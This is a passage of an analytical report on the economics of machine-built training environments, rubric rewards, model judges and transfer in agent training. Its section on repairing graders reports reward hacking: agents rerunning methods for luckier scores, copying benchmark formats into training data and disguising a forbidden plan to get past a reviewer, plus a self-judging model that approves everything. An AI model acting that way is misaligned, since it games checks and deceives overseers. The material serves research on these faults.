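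This turned roughly 8% of the original changes into 45,320 environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. Fu and colleagues then had a model attempt each task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice. That cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, so each one they used cost about $163, just below the $200 to $2,000 range for hand-built tasks. A laboratory with a stronger model would keep a different set. It would also discard some of the hand-built tasks it buys, which would raise the cost of each one it uses, so the saving is probably larger than these figures suggest.

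Fu and colleagues used the environments for imitation, not RL. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub bugs that they had kept out of the training set. The same model trained on an earlier collection solved 50.2%. With a 72-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, at 66.0% against 63.4%. The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the amount of training doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Each point therefore took more training than the last, but that would also happen with a gentle tail.

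Alibaba's Qwen team built far more in *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), filtering 33.3 million changes down to about a million and turning those into 807,693 environments in many programming languages. The main run succeeded on 75.9% of its attempts. Some of the test scripts searched the code for the expected text without running it, so the model that built the environments inspected every script and rejected any that did this. On a test set, the team's building model succeeded with 85% of Python projects but 58% of C or C++ projects. The team used the method on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score does not show how much the environments contributed. The paper does not appear to give a price per environment either.

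Other systems build environments without existing code. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 applications, such as shops and travel services, each with a database, about 35 tools and ten tasks. This cost about 57 cents per application. At each of the three stages with a reported success rate, 12% to 13% of attempts failed, mostly because of small errors that the model could repair itself. Wang and colleagues did use RL, and they report gains on three tool-use benchmarks that they had not designed the environments for. They combine database checks with a language model's judgement, because code checks alone sometimes reject correct work when the synthetic application malfunctions.

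The table also lists several smaller systems. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) builds imitations of existing applications for agents that use graphical interfaces, *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal, and *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns research papers into environments where an agent does research.

| System | Environments | Cost of each | Losses and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
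| *GUI-GENESIS* | 1,118 | $0.27 | 17% failed their own checks, but stayed in the set |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | $0.57 | 12–13% of attempts failed at each reported stage |
| Fu and colleagues | 45,320 | $20, or $163 for each one used | 92% of changes lost, then 80% of environments |
| Chen and colleagues, *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 | Not given | 24% of builds failed in the main run |
| *Envs-FORGE* | 100 per method | 23,000–29,000 tokens | 1.9–2.9 attempts per accepted environment |
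| *RSI-Forge* | 180 | 170 million tokens (median) | 79% needed repair |

### The price of one more kind

Replacing a $1,000 task with a $20 environment cuts the cost fiftyfold. This saving is enough to offset the added cost of 1.7 more nines with the i^-2 tail, but less than one with the i^-1.5 tail. Beyond that, each further nine multiplies the cost by the same factor as before.

Automation can keep pace with the tail only if the price of covering a new kind of task keeps falling. It may keep falling where most of the cost is language model output, as with Agent World Model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. If the price of covering a new kind fell as fast, a developer with a fixed yearly budget would gain a nine of coverage every 12 to 17 months with the i^-2 tail, and every two to three years with the i^-1.5 tail.

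But many new environments do not cover a new kind of situation. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents write a generator program once, which then produces each new environment in about 30 seconds of processor time without using a language model. A new kind of task requires a new generator, which people review. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines applications it has already built, which reduces the average to about 4,000 tokens per candidate task. These tasks can teach an agent to work across two applications, but do not prepare it for a third.

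Harder environments also cost much more to build. An accepted research environment in *RSI-Forge* takes about 6,000 times as many tokens as a terminal task in *Envs-FORGE*. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the research environment costs $170 and the terminal task less than three cents. If the remaining situations are harder to build as well as rarer, falling token prices have to offset both.

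Training would still cost money if environments were free. In the earlier customs forms example, the software copy and tasks cost $70,000 and the computing cost $14,000. If machines built the copy and tasks for free, the project would still need about 930 uses to pay for itself, down from 5,600. For a job that saves $840 over two years, the savings would cover the computing for only three tasks. Computing for training may also become cheaper, but not because machines build the environments.

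### Waymo's world model

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, is a close parallel for driving. It generates scenes that respond to the car's actions, including both camera images and distance measurements from laser sensors. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or test what would have happened if the car had driven differently.

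This partly addresses Koopman's kangaroo example, because an engineer can use a model trained on general video to generate a kangaroo. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam recordings into simulations, which adds situations that other drivers have faced. Someone still has to think of the request or find the recording, and then decide what the car should have done.

Waymo has not published a price per scene or a comparison of failures before and after training with the model. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company says that the model will help it expand into more markets. Waymo did open many cities in 2026, but its expansion had already begun to accelerate. Its cars also failed repeatedly in freeway construction zones after the announcement. None of the published scenes shows a freeway work zone, though Waymo may have simulated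 many in private. In the same year, Waymo had to recall cars that slowed for a flooded lane without stopping, so being able to generate flood scenes evidently did not ensure that the cars would respond correctly to a flood.

### Missing situations and faulty lessons

Generators tend to produce what they already represent well. Wang and colleagues started with the names of 100 popular websites and asked for tasks that users were likely to perform. They removed near-duplicates and limited the most common categories, but this process is still unlikely to produce a customs broker's obscure shipping software.

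*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model both writes small games and learns to play them. When the model wrote without outside material, its games became so alike that a measure of variety fell to 0.04, which means that 100 games contained about as much variety as four completely different ones. When the researchers gave it passages from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, the figure was 0.68. Outside material can therefore make a generator's output more varied, but documents cover only what somebody has written down.

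Checking the tasks can narrow their range further. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) describes Endless Terminals, a system that has a leading model attempt each new task 16 times and discards the tasks it never solves. This filter removes about half of the tasks that survive the building stage. Many of these are impossible, but others are possible tasks beyond the leading model's ability, which a frontier laboratory most needs. A person could tell the two apart with a blind solve, but this takes expert labour. Tasks built from an existing program or a recorded repair avoid the problem because they have a known solution.

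Faulty environments can harm training as well as waste money. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes machine-made tasks with leaked answers, which let an agent score without doing the work, and others whose wrong reference answers penalised correct solutions. RL on 3,500 tasks chosen at random from that collection gave a clearly lower average score than the paper's own method, which filters out bad tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained on checked and repaired websites also did better outside those websites than agents trained on the raw versions. The checks took an average of 18 minutes per environment and did not rely on people, so repair can be quick when software can recognise the fault.

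The consistency of an error can matter more than how often it occurs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which graders that always accepted the same kind of wrong answer could make training stall or collapse, while random errors did less damage. A generator that misunderstands a situation is likely to repeat the mistake in every copy. People make such mistakes too. The same paper cites an audit in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined in two established coding collections accepted a wrong repair. One was SWE-bench Verified, so the scores above may be somewhat inflated.

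Errors that appear in use can guide a generator towards situations it would not otherwise have produced. Microsoft built environments around controls that its agent kept getting wrong, and Mobileye's Meteor likewise starts with a driving model's failures. One failure can lead to hundreds of variations, but this approach does not reveal failures that have not yet happened.

### Agents that build their own environments

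If agents could build good environments without help, a better agent would produce better training for its successor, which would then build better environments. Some people expect this loop to cause a sudden acceleration once agents pass a critical level of ability. Greenblatt argued in September 2025 that the effect would be gradual. He reasoned that long before agents can do the whole job, they will help people build mediocre environments, so part of the benefit arrives early and is already included in the existing rate of progress. He saw no particular reason to expect a threshold, especially within a year.

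He also roughly estimated when agents could make environments mostly alone. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so an agent would need at least 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected agents to reach that level in about three years. He accepted that the loop could eventually make progress faster than exponential, but expected even that acceleration to build up slowly.

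Parts of this have happened sooner than he expected. By March 2026 he thought that, with the right set-up, agents could complete half of the software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In *RSI-Forge*, published that October, agents wrote, reviewed and reproduced research environments, although most needed repairs along the way. Automated building has also become part of normal development. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes pipelines that prepare code repositories and generate terminal tasks for its RL training.

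SPADE is a small working example of the loop. The model writes a game and a hint, then plays the game with and without the hint. It gets more reward for games in which the hint makes a large difference and for games it wins about half the time, so games that are too easy or impossible bring little reward. This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight held-out benchmarks from 50.2% to 58.3%, compared with 53.0% after training on a fixed collection of 400 hand-engineered environments. SPADE's gains were 6 to 18 points on puzzles that resemble the games but only about one point on competition mathematics. Even late in training, only about a third of the games were at a useful difficulty.

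Results from other systems are also uneven. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model with four billion parameters redesigned its own training for a path-finding game. It got better at this after some RL, but the resulting agents improved by about six percentage points with three players and by under three with five. *RSI-Env* (2026) gives agents more freedom, letting them write training data, choose training methods and change the software around the model. They improved the abilities they targeted, but some got worse at other things.

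This evidence fits gradual gains better than a sudden jump. In mid-2026, laboratories were still buying large numbers of tasks from human experts, which would make little sense if their models could already produce equally useful ones. When Greenblatt raised his forecasts that spring, he cited stronger models, better software around them and more computing for training, and did not list self-built environments among his main reasons. He was unsure whether building environments was one of the tasks at which agents had become so strong, because an environment's quality is hard to check. An agent can run a program to see that it works, but may need a person to judge whether it rewards the wrong thing.

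## Rewards for work that has no answer key

The environments that machines build most easily come with an exact check, such as a test script or a database query. Much professional work has no such check. A lawyer's memo to a client, for example, is hard to write a grader for.

### Grading a client memo

Suppose a company rents an office and asks its lawyer whether it can leave halfway through the lease. The lease allows this on only one date, provided the company gives six months' written notice, pays a $90,000 fee and owes no rent on the day it leaves. An agent has to read the lease and the company's emails and write the advice.

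An exact check can compare the notice deadline and the fee stated in the memo with known values. This check is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but a memo can pass it and still be dangerous. If the memo omits the condition about unpaid rent, the company may give notice on time and then lose its right to leave because of one late payment.

A rubric can cover that condition. The lawyer who writes it might give a weight of 4 to the deadline, 3 to the unpaid rent, 2 to the fee and 1 to a clear recommendation. A language model acting as judge reads the memo and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the memo earns:

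R = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. A memo that leaves out the unpaid rent scores 0.7. A memo that includes the rent but leaves out the fee and the recommendation also scores 0.7, though the client would be much safer with the second memo. The lawyer can fix this by giving zero to any memo that fails a vital criterion, but has to know beforehand which criteria are vital.

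Both graders miss whatever their author did not think of. The emails may suggest that the landlord wants the building back and would pay the company to leave. A good lawyer would notice this, but the agent gets no credit for noticing it. Neither grader measures proportion, so a memo that lists thirty remote risks can meet all four criteria and leave the client with no idea what to do. The lawyer can add criteria for these faults, usually after reading memos that have them.

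### Four ways to compute the reward

The simplest reward is exact match, which is 1 if the agent's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Even when the reference answer is short, a correct answer can score 0 because it is worded differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether quantum physics is deterministic, with the reference answer "No". A model that replies "Quantum physics is not deterministic" scores 0.

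Their alternative uses the model's own probabilities in place of a comparison of words. The model writes several pieces of reasoning about the question. After each one, the algorithm computes how likely the model is to conclude with the answer it gave, a, and how likely it is to conclude with the reference answer, a*. The reward is an average of the second probability, weighted by the first:

R = Σ π(a|sⱼ) π(a*|sⱼ) / Σ π(a|sⱼ)

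Here sⱼ is the j-th piece of reasoning, and π(a|sⱼ) is the probability that the model ends it with answer a. Suppose that after one piece of reasoning the probability is 0.4 for the longer wording and 0.5 for "No", and that after another it is 0.1 for each. The reward for the longer wording is then (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.42.

Xiao and colleagues used a graded reward to train a four-billion-parameter model on 50,000 university-level questions from fields such as physics, biology and finance. The model averaged 48.7% on six tests, compared with 46.5% after training with exact match, but training took about 50% more computing time. The graded reward gives partial credit to some wrong answers. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, the model received 0.75 for answering 14 and 0.31 for answering 13.

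This method still needs a reference answer for every question, and the answer has to be short. However it reasons, a model has no realistic chance of reproducing a lawyer's four-page memo word for word, so the formula could help grade the deadline but not the advice.

For longer work, developers use rubrics. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a task where software could check the results exactly. The prompts asked for text that met stated requirements, such as having exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. In the rubric training, one language model turned each prompt into a checklist and another judged each item. The reward was the share of items met, which is the rubric formula with equal weights. The researchers used the software to measure the results. A seven-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that tests such instructions,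 rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the software instead of the judge reached 88.9%.

Partial credit lets GRPO compare attempts even when they all fail. If eight memos all miss the deadline, exact match gives no signal, but a rubric can still rank them. But the judge's mistakes can also distort training. Suppose the eight memos are equally good, and the judge gives one 0.8 and the others 0.7. Because standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, that memo gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single working patch gets when seven others fail.

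Partial credit also gives high rewards to answers that narrowly fail. The stronger judge that Dash and colleagues used wrongly accepted about 29% of unmet requirements and wrongly rejected 14% of those met. At those error rates, an answer that meets four requirements out of five earns about 0.75 on average. When the same judge gave a single verdict on the whole answer, it passed only about 29% of failing answers. The extra credit does little harm if the missing requirement is minor, such as a bullet point, but it does more if the requirement is essential, such as paying the rent.

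Dash and colleagues also tried letting the model judge its own answers, which saves the cost of running a separate judge. A model can then raise its reward by approving more, without writing any better. With no safeguards, its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, as it came to approve almost everything. The researchers therefore trained it to maximise three terms together:

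A + λ₁V − λ₂P

A is the checklist reward for the model's answers, and V is its accuracy on judgements whose correct result is known. P is how often it approves items in answers that failed the checklist as a whole. The two λs set how much the safeguards count. This version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a much smaller gain than training with the separate judge produced in 500.

| Reward | Training material | Before | After | What people still have to supply |
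|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Xiao and colleagues) | 50,000 university-level questions | 30.8% | 46.5% | A reference answer for every question |
| Expected reference answer (Xiao and colleagues) | The same | 30.8% | 48.7% | The same |
| Checklist with a separate judge (Dash and colleagues) | 56,339 prompts with stated requirements | 73.9% | 85.0% | Prompts whose requirements split into yes-or-no items |
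| Checklist judged by the model itself (Dash and colleagues) | The same | 73.9% | 77.0% | The same, plus judgements with known results |

Every score in the table comes from a test that has an answer key, even when the training reward did not use one. Those tests show that the rewards worked. A developer who trains an agent to write memos has no such test and has to rely on the judge.

### How good the judges are

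Model judges do well at assessing everyday helpfulness. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a model judge's choices between two replies with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, using only one speaker per language. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same reply 88% to 93% of the time.

Complicated work is harder to score, even when it is known whether an attempt succeeded. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model score pairs of attempts at tasks in a command-line terminal, one successful and one failed. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time. They broke such ties by averaging over all the scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Also averaging over three criteria put the successful attempt first in 78.3% of pairs, compared with 75% to 76% for any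 one criterion. Using such scores as a reward brought a small gain in GRPO training on mathematics, making it about 1.1 times as efficient in its use of attempts.

Judges do much worse when they have to decide which of two pieces of professional work is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match them 77% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The test is too small to rank the models, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, but it gives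 no sign that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get stronger.

A judge can be given the correct rubric and still grade by a different criterion, which is how Fable 5 lost many of its points. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to dwell on how well each proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

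The researchers did not agree easily either. Ten of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs whose scores were less than two points apart on a five-point scale. The models were therefore failing on pairs where at least one expert thought one proposal was fairly clearly better.

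Transcripts of the discussions partly explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which more careful reading can fix. In 23% the researchers expected different results from a technique, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More discussion may not settle these two kinds of disagreement, and a judge trained on one person's labels will partly learn that person's priorities. *TIGER* (2026) measured such an effect with language models as the raters. Reward models trained on one rater's scores predicted that rater's preferences 8 to 9 points better than reward models trained on another rater's scores did.

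A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. The objection has some force, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although most of the other models did not improve.

Even a judge that matched experts' preferences perfectly could reward unsafe or inaccurate answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between pairs of AI answers with their detailed ratings of the same answers. Models that ranked high on preference still often failed on harmlessness and accuracy. Surface features of the answers explained slightly more of the preferences than differences in safety did. The clinicians could evidently see the faults when they rated answers against a rubric, so a good part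 of the problem was asking which answer they preferred.

### When an experiment can do the grading

Agents do far better at research when they can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that scored near chance on TASTE. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and measured the results on public benchmarks.

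Twenty-eight researchers with published work on these faults also submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so making many attempts is a realistic way to use agents. An agent that cannot predict which proposal is best can try them all, provided each one can be scored reliably.

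People still had to build the evaluation. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks per fault and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. For each benchmark, they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, then took the geometric mean of the shares. A method that gains 50% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an arithmetic mean of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so gains on some benchmarks cannot make up for a complete failure on another. A lawyer could combine the criteria for the memo in the same way. The researchers also kept one more benchmark hidden and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

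This carefully designed grader also missed some losses. The winning methods lowered the models' IFEval scores for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed the check on general abilities because drops of that size were within its margin of error. A bigger test would have caught smaller losses, but it would have slowed each of the hundreds of trials.

Other tests of research skill show the same divide. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human expert. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The forum writer frmsaul (2026),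 in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, concludes that laboratories can hand measurable problems to AI, while people still decide which measures are worth improving.

Replacing a judge with an experiment can be expensive. One run in Sherburn's test may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a standard AI processor. Training on such a problem with 64 attempts would take up to 2,560 processor-hours, or about $5,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. By comparison, Mercor's example training run used about $280 of computing per task. For the memo, the true result might be a court case three years later, which is too late to use as a reward.

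### Repairing the grader for each new agent

Reward hacking means that graders have to be revised repeatedly, because one that was good enough for one agent may not be good enough for the next. Suppose an early agent writes short, plain memos, and the rubric ranks them sensibly. A later agent learns that the judge marks the criterion about unpaid rent as met whenever the words appear, so it attaches a list of every condition in the lease. The lawyer adds a penalty for padding, and a still more capable agent learns to write padding that looks relevant. At each stage, somebody has to read high-scoring memos and notice that they are bad.

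Large training runs make even obscure loopholes easy to find. In a run of 100 million attempts, like Reflection AI's, a trick that occurs in one attempt in a million would turn up about 100 times, and the algorithm would reinforce it each time. As with rare driving situations, a developer can fix only the loopholes that have already appeared. A stronger agent can also find loopholes that a weaker one would never have hit by chance.

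In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitoring model flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also say that people have to choose new benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones, so a grader may need replacing even if no agent cheats.

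The cost of repairing graders depends on whether the fault is in the individual rubrics or in a judge they share. If a laboratory has 50,000 tasks with rubrics and each new model requires an hour of expert work on every rubric, repairs at $150 an hour cost $7.5 million per model. If the fault is in a shared judge, a single repair may fix all the tasks. To test directly how quickly graders become unreliable, a laboratory could train successive models against the same grader and have experts count the bad answers among each model's highest-scoring ones.

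A model can also follow the rules and still write what the grader will score highly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Possible reasons include poor graders in training, missing skills and missing context.

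### What a laboratory pays once and what it pays again

A laboratory can use one good judge across many domains, so part of the cost is fixed. Kwok and colleagues used one scoring method for software, robotics and medicine with no extra training, although someone had to write criteria for each. Stronger judges may also need less help. With the smaller of two judges, Dash and colleagues scored 3.4 points higher on IFEval by using checklists than by asking for one overall verdict. With the larger judge, the overall verdict did slightly better.

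The criteria are harder to share, and in that study both the criteria and the judge affected the score. In shorter training runs with machine-written checklists, the score stayed at about 74% when the untrained model acted as judge and reached 84.0% with the larger judge. Replacing those checklists with the true requirements raised it to 86.6%, and then replacing the larger judge with exact software raised it only to 87.2%. Once the judge was good, most of the remaining gap came from the criteria. The requirements in that study were as simple as counting bullet points, but for a memo, a diagnosis or a research proposal, someone who knows the field has to say what matters. TASTE suggests that current models cannot yet be relied on to work this out themselves.

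The time researchers spent on TASTE gives a rough price for expert labels. For each of 45 questions, four researchers each spent about 18 minutes reading and scoring and another 12 discussing. That comes to 90 hours for 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. Each of the two human researchers in *TIGER* rated 2,000 ideas. At $150 an hour, 2,000 comparisons of TASTE's quality would cost about $300,000, as much as a faithful copy of Slack. If each use of the trained agent saved $1,200, as in the earlier example of a lawyer's job, the labels would pay for themselves after 250 uses. At the $15 saved on a customs form, that would take 20,000 uses.

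A laboratory would not have to repeat this work for every kind of situation. Advice about a lease and advice about a loan have much in common, such as the need to state deadlines and point out conditions that could cancel a right. The work therefore probably recurs with each new field more than with each new task, with smaller additions for unusual cases and for repairs when a stronger agent arrives. The size of those additions depends on how far a judge's training in one field carries over to the next, which neither TASTE nor the checklist experiments measured.

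Cheaper environments do little to reduce the cost of rubrics. Suppose software builds an environment for $20 and an expert spends two hours on its rubric at $150 an hour. The rubric accounts for $300 of the $320 total, so making the environment ten times cheaper saves only $18.

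## Experiments on transfer to tasks outside the training set

A laboratory does not need to build an environment and write a rubric for a rare task if training on other tasks already makes the agent good at it. Such transfer is the best reason to expect that the long tail will not limit agents. Researchers measure it by training a model on one set of tasks and testing it on another. The results depend heavily on how different the two sets are.

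### What a fair test needs

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to fill in customs forms and finds that it writes better legal memos than last year's agent. If the new agent started from a newer base model, that model may explain the improvement. A fair test compares the trained model with the same model before training. A comparison of two kinds of training also has to give both the same amount of compute, since otherwise one may do better only because it had more practice. Researchers must keep the test tasks out of the training set and state how much the two sets of tasks differ.

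Transfer tasks vary in how far they are from the training tasks. An agent trained on cargo forms faces a new task in a known environment when it gets a form for a new type of cargo in the same software. It faces a new environment if it has to fill in the same form in another company's software, with different menus and error messages. Advising on a lease would be a new domain. This distance can greatly affect performance. Microsoft's Echoverse agent, for example, improved far more in the twelve applications it had practised in than on live websites.

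Transfer results are also hard to interpret when the experiment starts from a base model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may be able to solve a problem but keep writing past the answer or put it in the wrong format. Almost any RL can fix this, which raises scores on every test at once even though the model has learned little new.

Researchers had already seen narrow learning in video games with procedurally generated levels. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

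### From mathematics to code and conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-controlled test of different training prompts and rewards. The main runs all started from the same four-billion-parameter base model and used the same algorithm, with 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores the whole response. The chat requests have no known answers, so runs on them always used the reward model.

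The table gives scores on MATH500 (mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming problems), and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's conversational reply to a reference reply.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
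| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics set contained almost no programming. Training on chat did about as well in both mathematics and programming, using a reward model that was given no reference answers. The choice of prompts and reward therefore made little difference to performance in these two fields.

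For conversation it mattered a great deal. The two runs with answer checks reached only 30% and 35%, and more checked questions did not help. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as those runs used, scored 30%. With the reward model, the score rose as the prompts became more open-ended. The exact figures depend on the judge. A second one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the mathematics run 9% and the chat run 22%, but put them in the same order. These results are discouraging for a laboratory that trains only on work with exact checks and hopes that everything else will follow.

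It is less certain how much of the programming gain is new ability. Yin and colleagues repeated some runs with a base model twice as large from the same family. Before training, the larger model scored 33% on HumanEval and the smaller one 59%. After training on mathematics, they scored 87% and 83%. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming, so its low starting score probably reflects answers in an unusable form. The speed of the gain suggests the same thing. In the chat runs, the programming score reached 83.5% with 1,000 prompts and was no higher with 5,000.

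The evidence that the models reasoned better is stronger for mathematics. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 27% of answers to between 20% and 22%, while formatting errors were below 2% even before training. Training also raised the share of harder competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. However, the reward model may also explain the transfer from chat to mathematics. It was trained on a large collection of human preferences, and people tend to prefer correct answers, so it may have rewarded good reasoning without an answer key.

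Transfer can also be negative. When the researchers trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its conversation score fell from 61% to 52%. Training the base model to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions did worse, lowering its MATH500 score to 66% and its score on graduate-level science questions from 43% to 10%. The calculations about the tail have so far assumed that gains last, but if later training undoes some of them, a developer has to repeat the work.

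All of these models answered in a single reply, without tools. An agent has more ways to fail, because it acts over many steps and has to respond to what happens after each one.

### A small search agent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the passages it gets back, and then searches again or answers. All its training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires linking two to four facts. The researchers then tested it on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. Three of those six contain simpler questions that need only one fact.

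Before training, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on 9.2% of questions, averaged over the benchmarks. The researchers tried three reward formulas with three runs each, and after the same amount of training the averages were between 27.1% and 30.7%. The best run continued for longer, reached 35.2% and was still improving. A full run cost about $120 to $140 in rented computing, which is cheap for an improvement on six benchmarks the agent had not been trained on.

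However, this was transfer over a short distance, since the agent handled the new tasks with the same search tool and the same copy of Wikipedia. Much of what carried over seems to have been knowing when to stop searching, which helps with any question. Early in training, the agent often searched until it hit the length limit and left the question unanswered. In the best run, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, and with both formulas that gave partial credit, only about 1% of attempts still hit the limit at the end of training.

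Several features of the experiment exaggerate the gain or make it harder to interpret. Jayadas and colleagues picked the best version from each run by its score on the same questions they report, which favours versions that did well by chance. They did not compare RL with imitation on the same data. Better wording of the instructions had also raised the score about elevenfold before any training, so even a model this small clearly had some ability that its untrained score did not reveal.

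### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Experiments that move an agent into a new environment have produced smaller gains. The best evidence comes from systems that build environments automatically. The table compares some of their results with the two studies above. Its last column gives the percentage of the original failures that training removed, which would have to be 90% to gain a nine of reliability.

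| Training | Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Yin and colleagues) | Programming problems | 58.5% | 82.9% | 59% |
| Linked questions (Jayadas and colleagues) | Seven question sets, same search tool | 9.2% | 27.1–30.7% | 20–24% |
| Some types of date picker (Microsoft) | Types the agent had never seen | 34% | 54% | 30% |
| Twelve web applications (Microsoft) | Two live-website benchmarks | 66.5% and 40.5% | 71.5% and 43.4% | 15% and 5% |
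| Games the model wrote itself (SPADE) | Eight held-out benchmarks | 50.2% | 58.3% | 16% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models and the amounts of training differ. Microsoft's two rows are the most comparable, and the gain was larger on new versions of one control than on whole new websites. On the live websites, most of the gain came from imitation rather than RL. SPADE's gains were mostly on puzzles that resembled its games.

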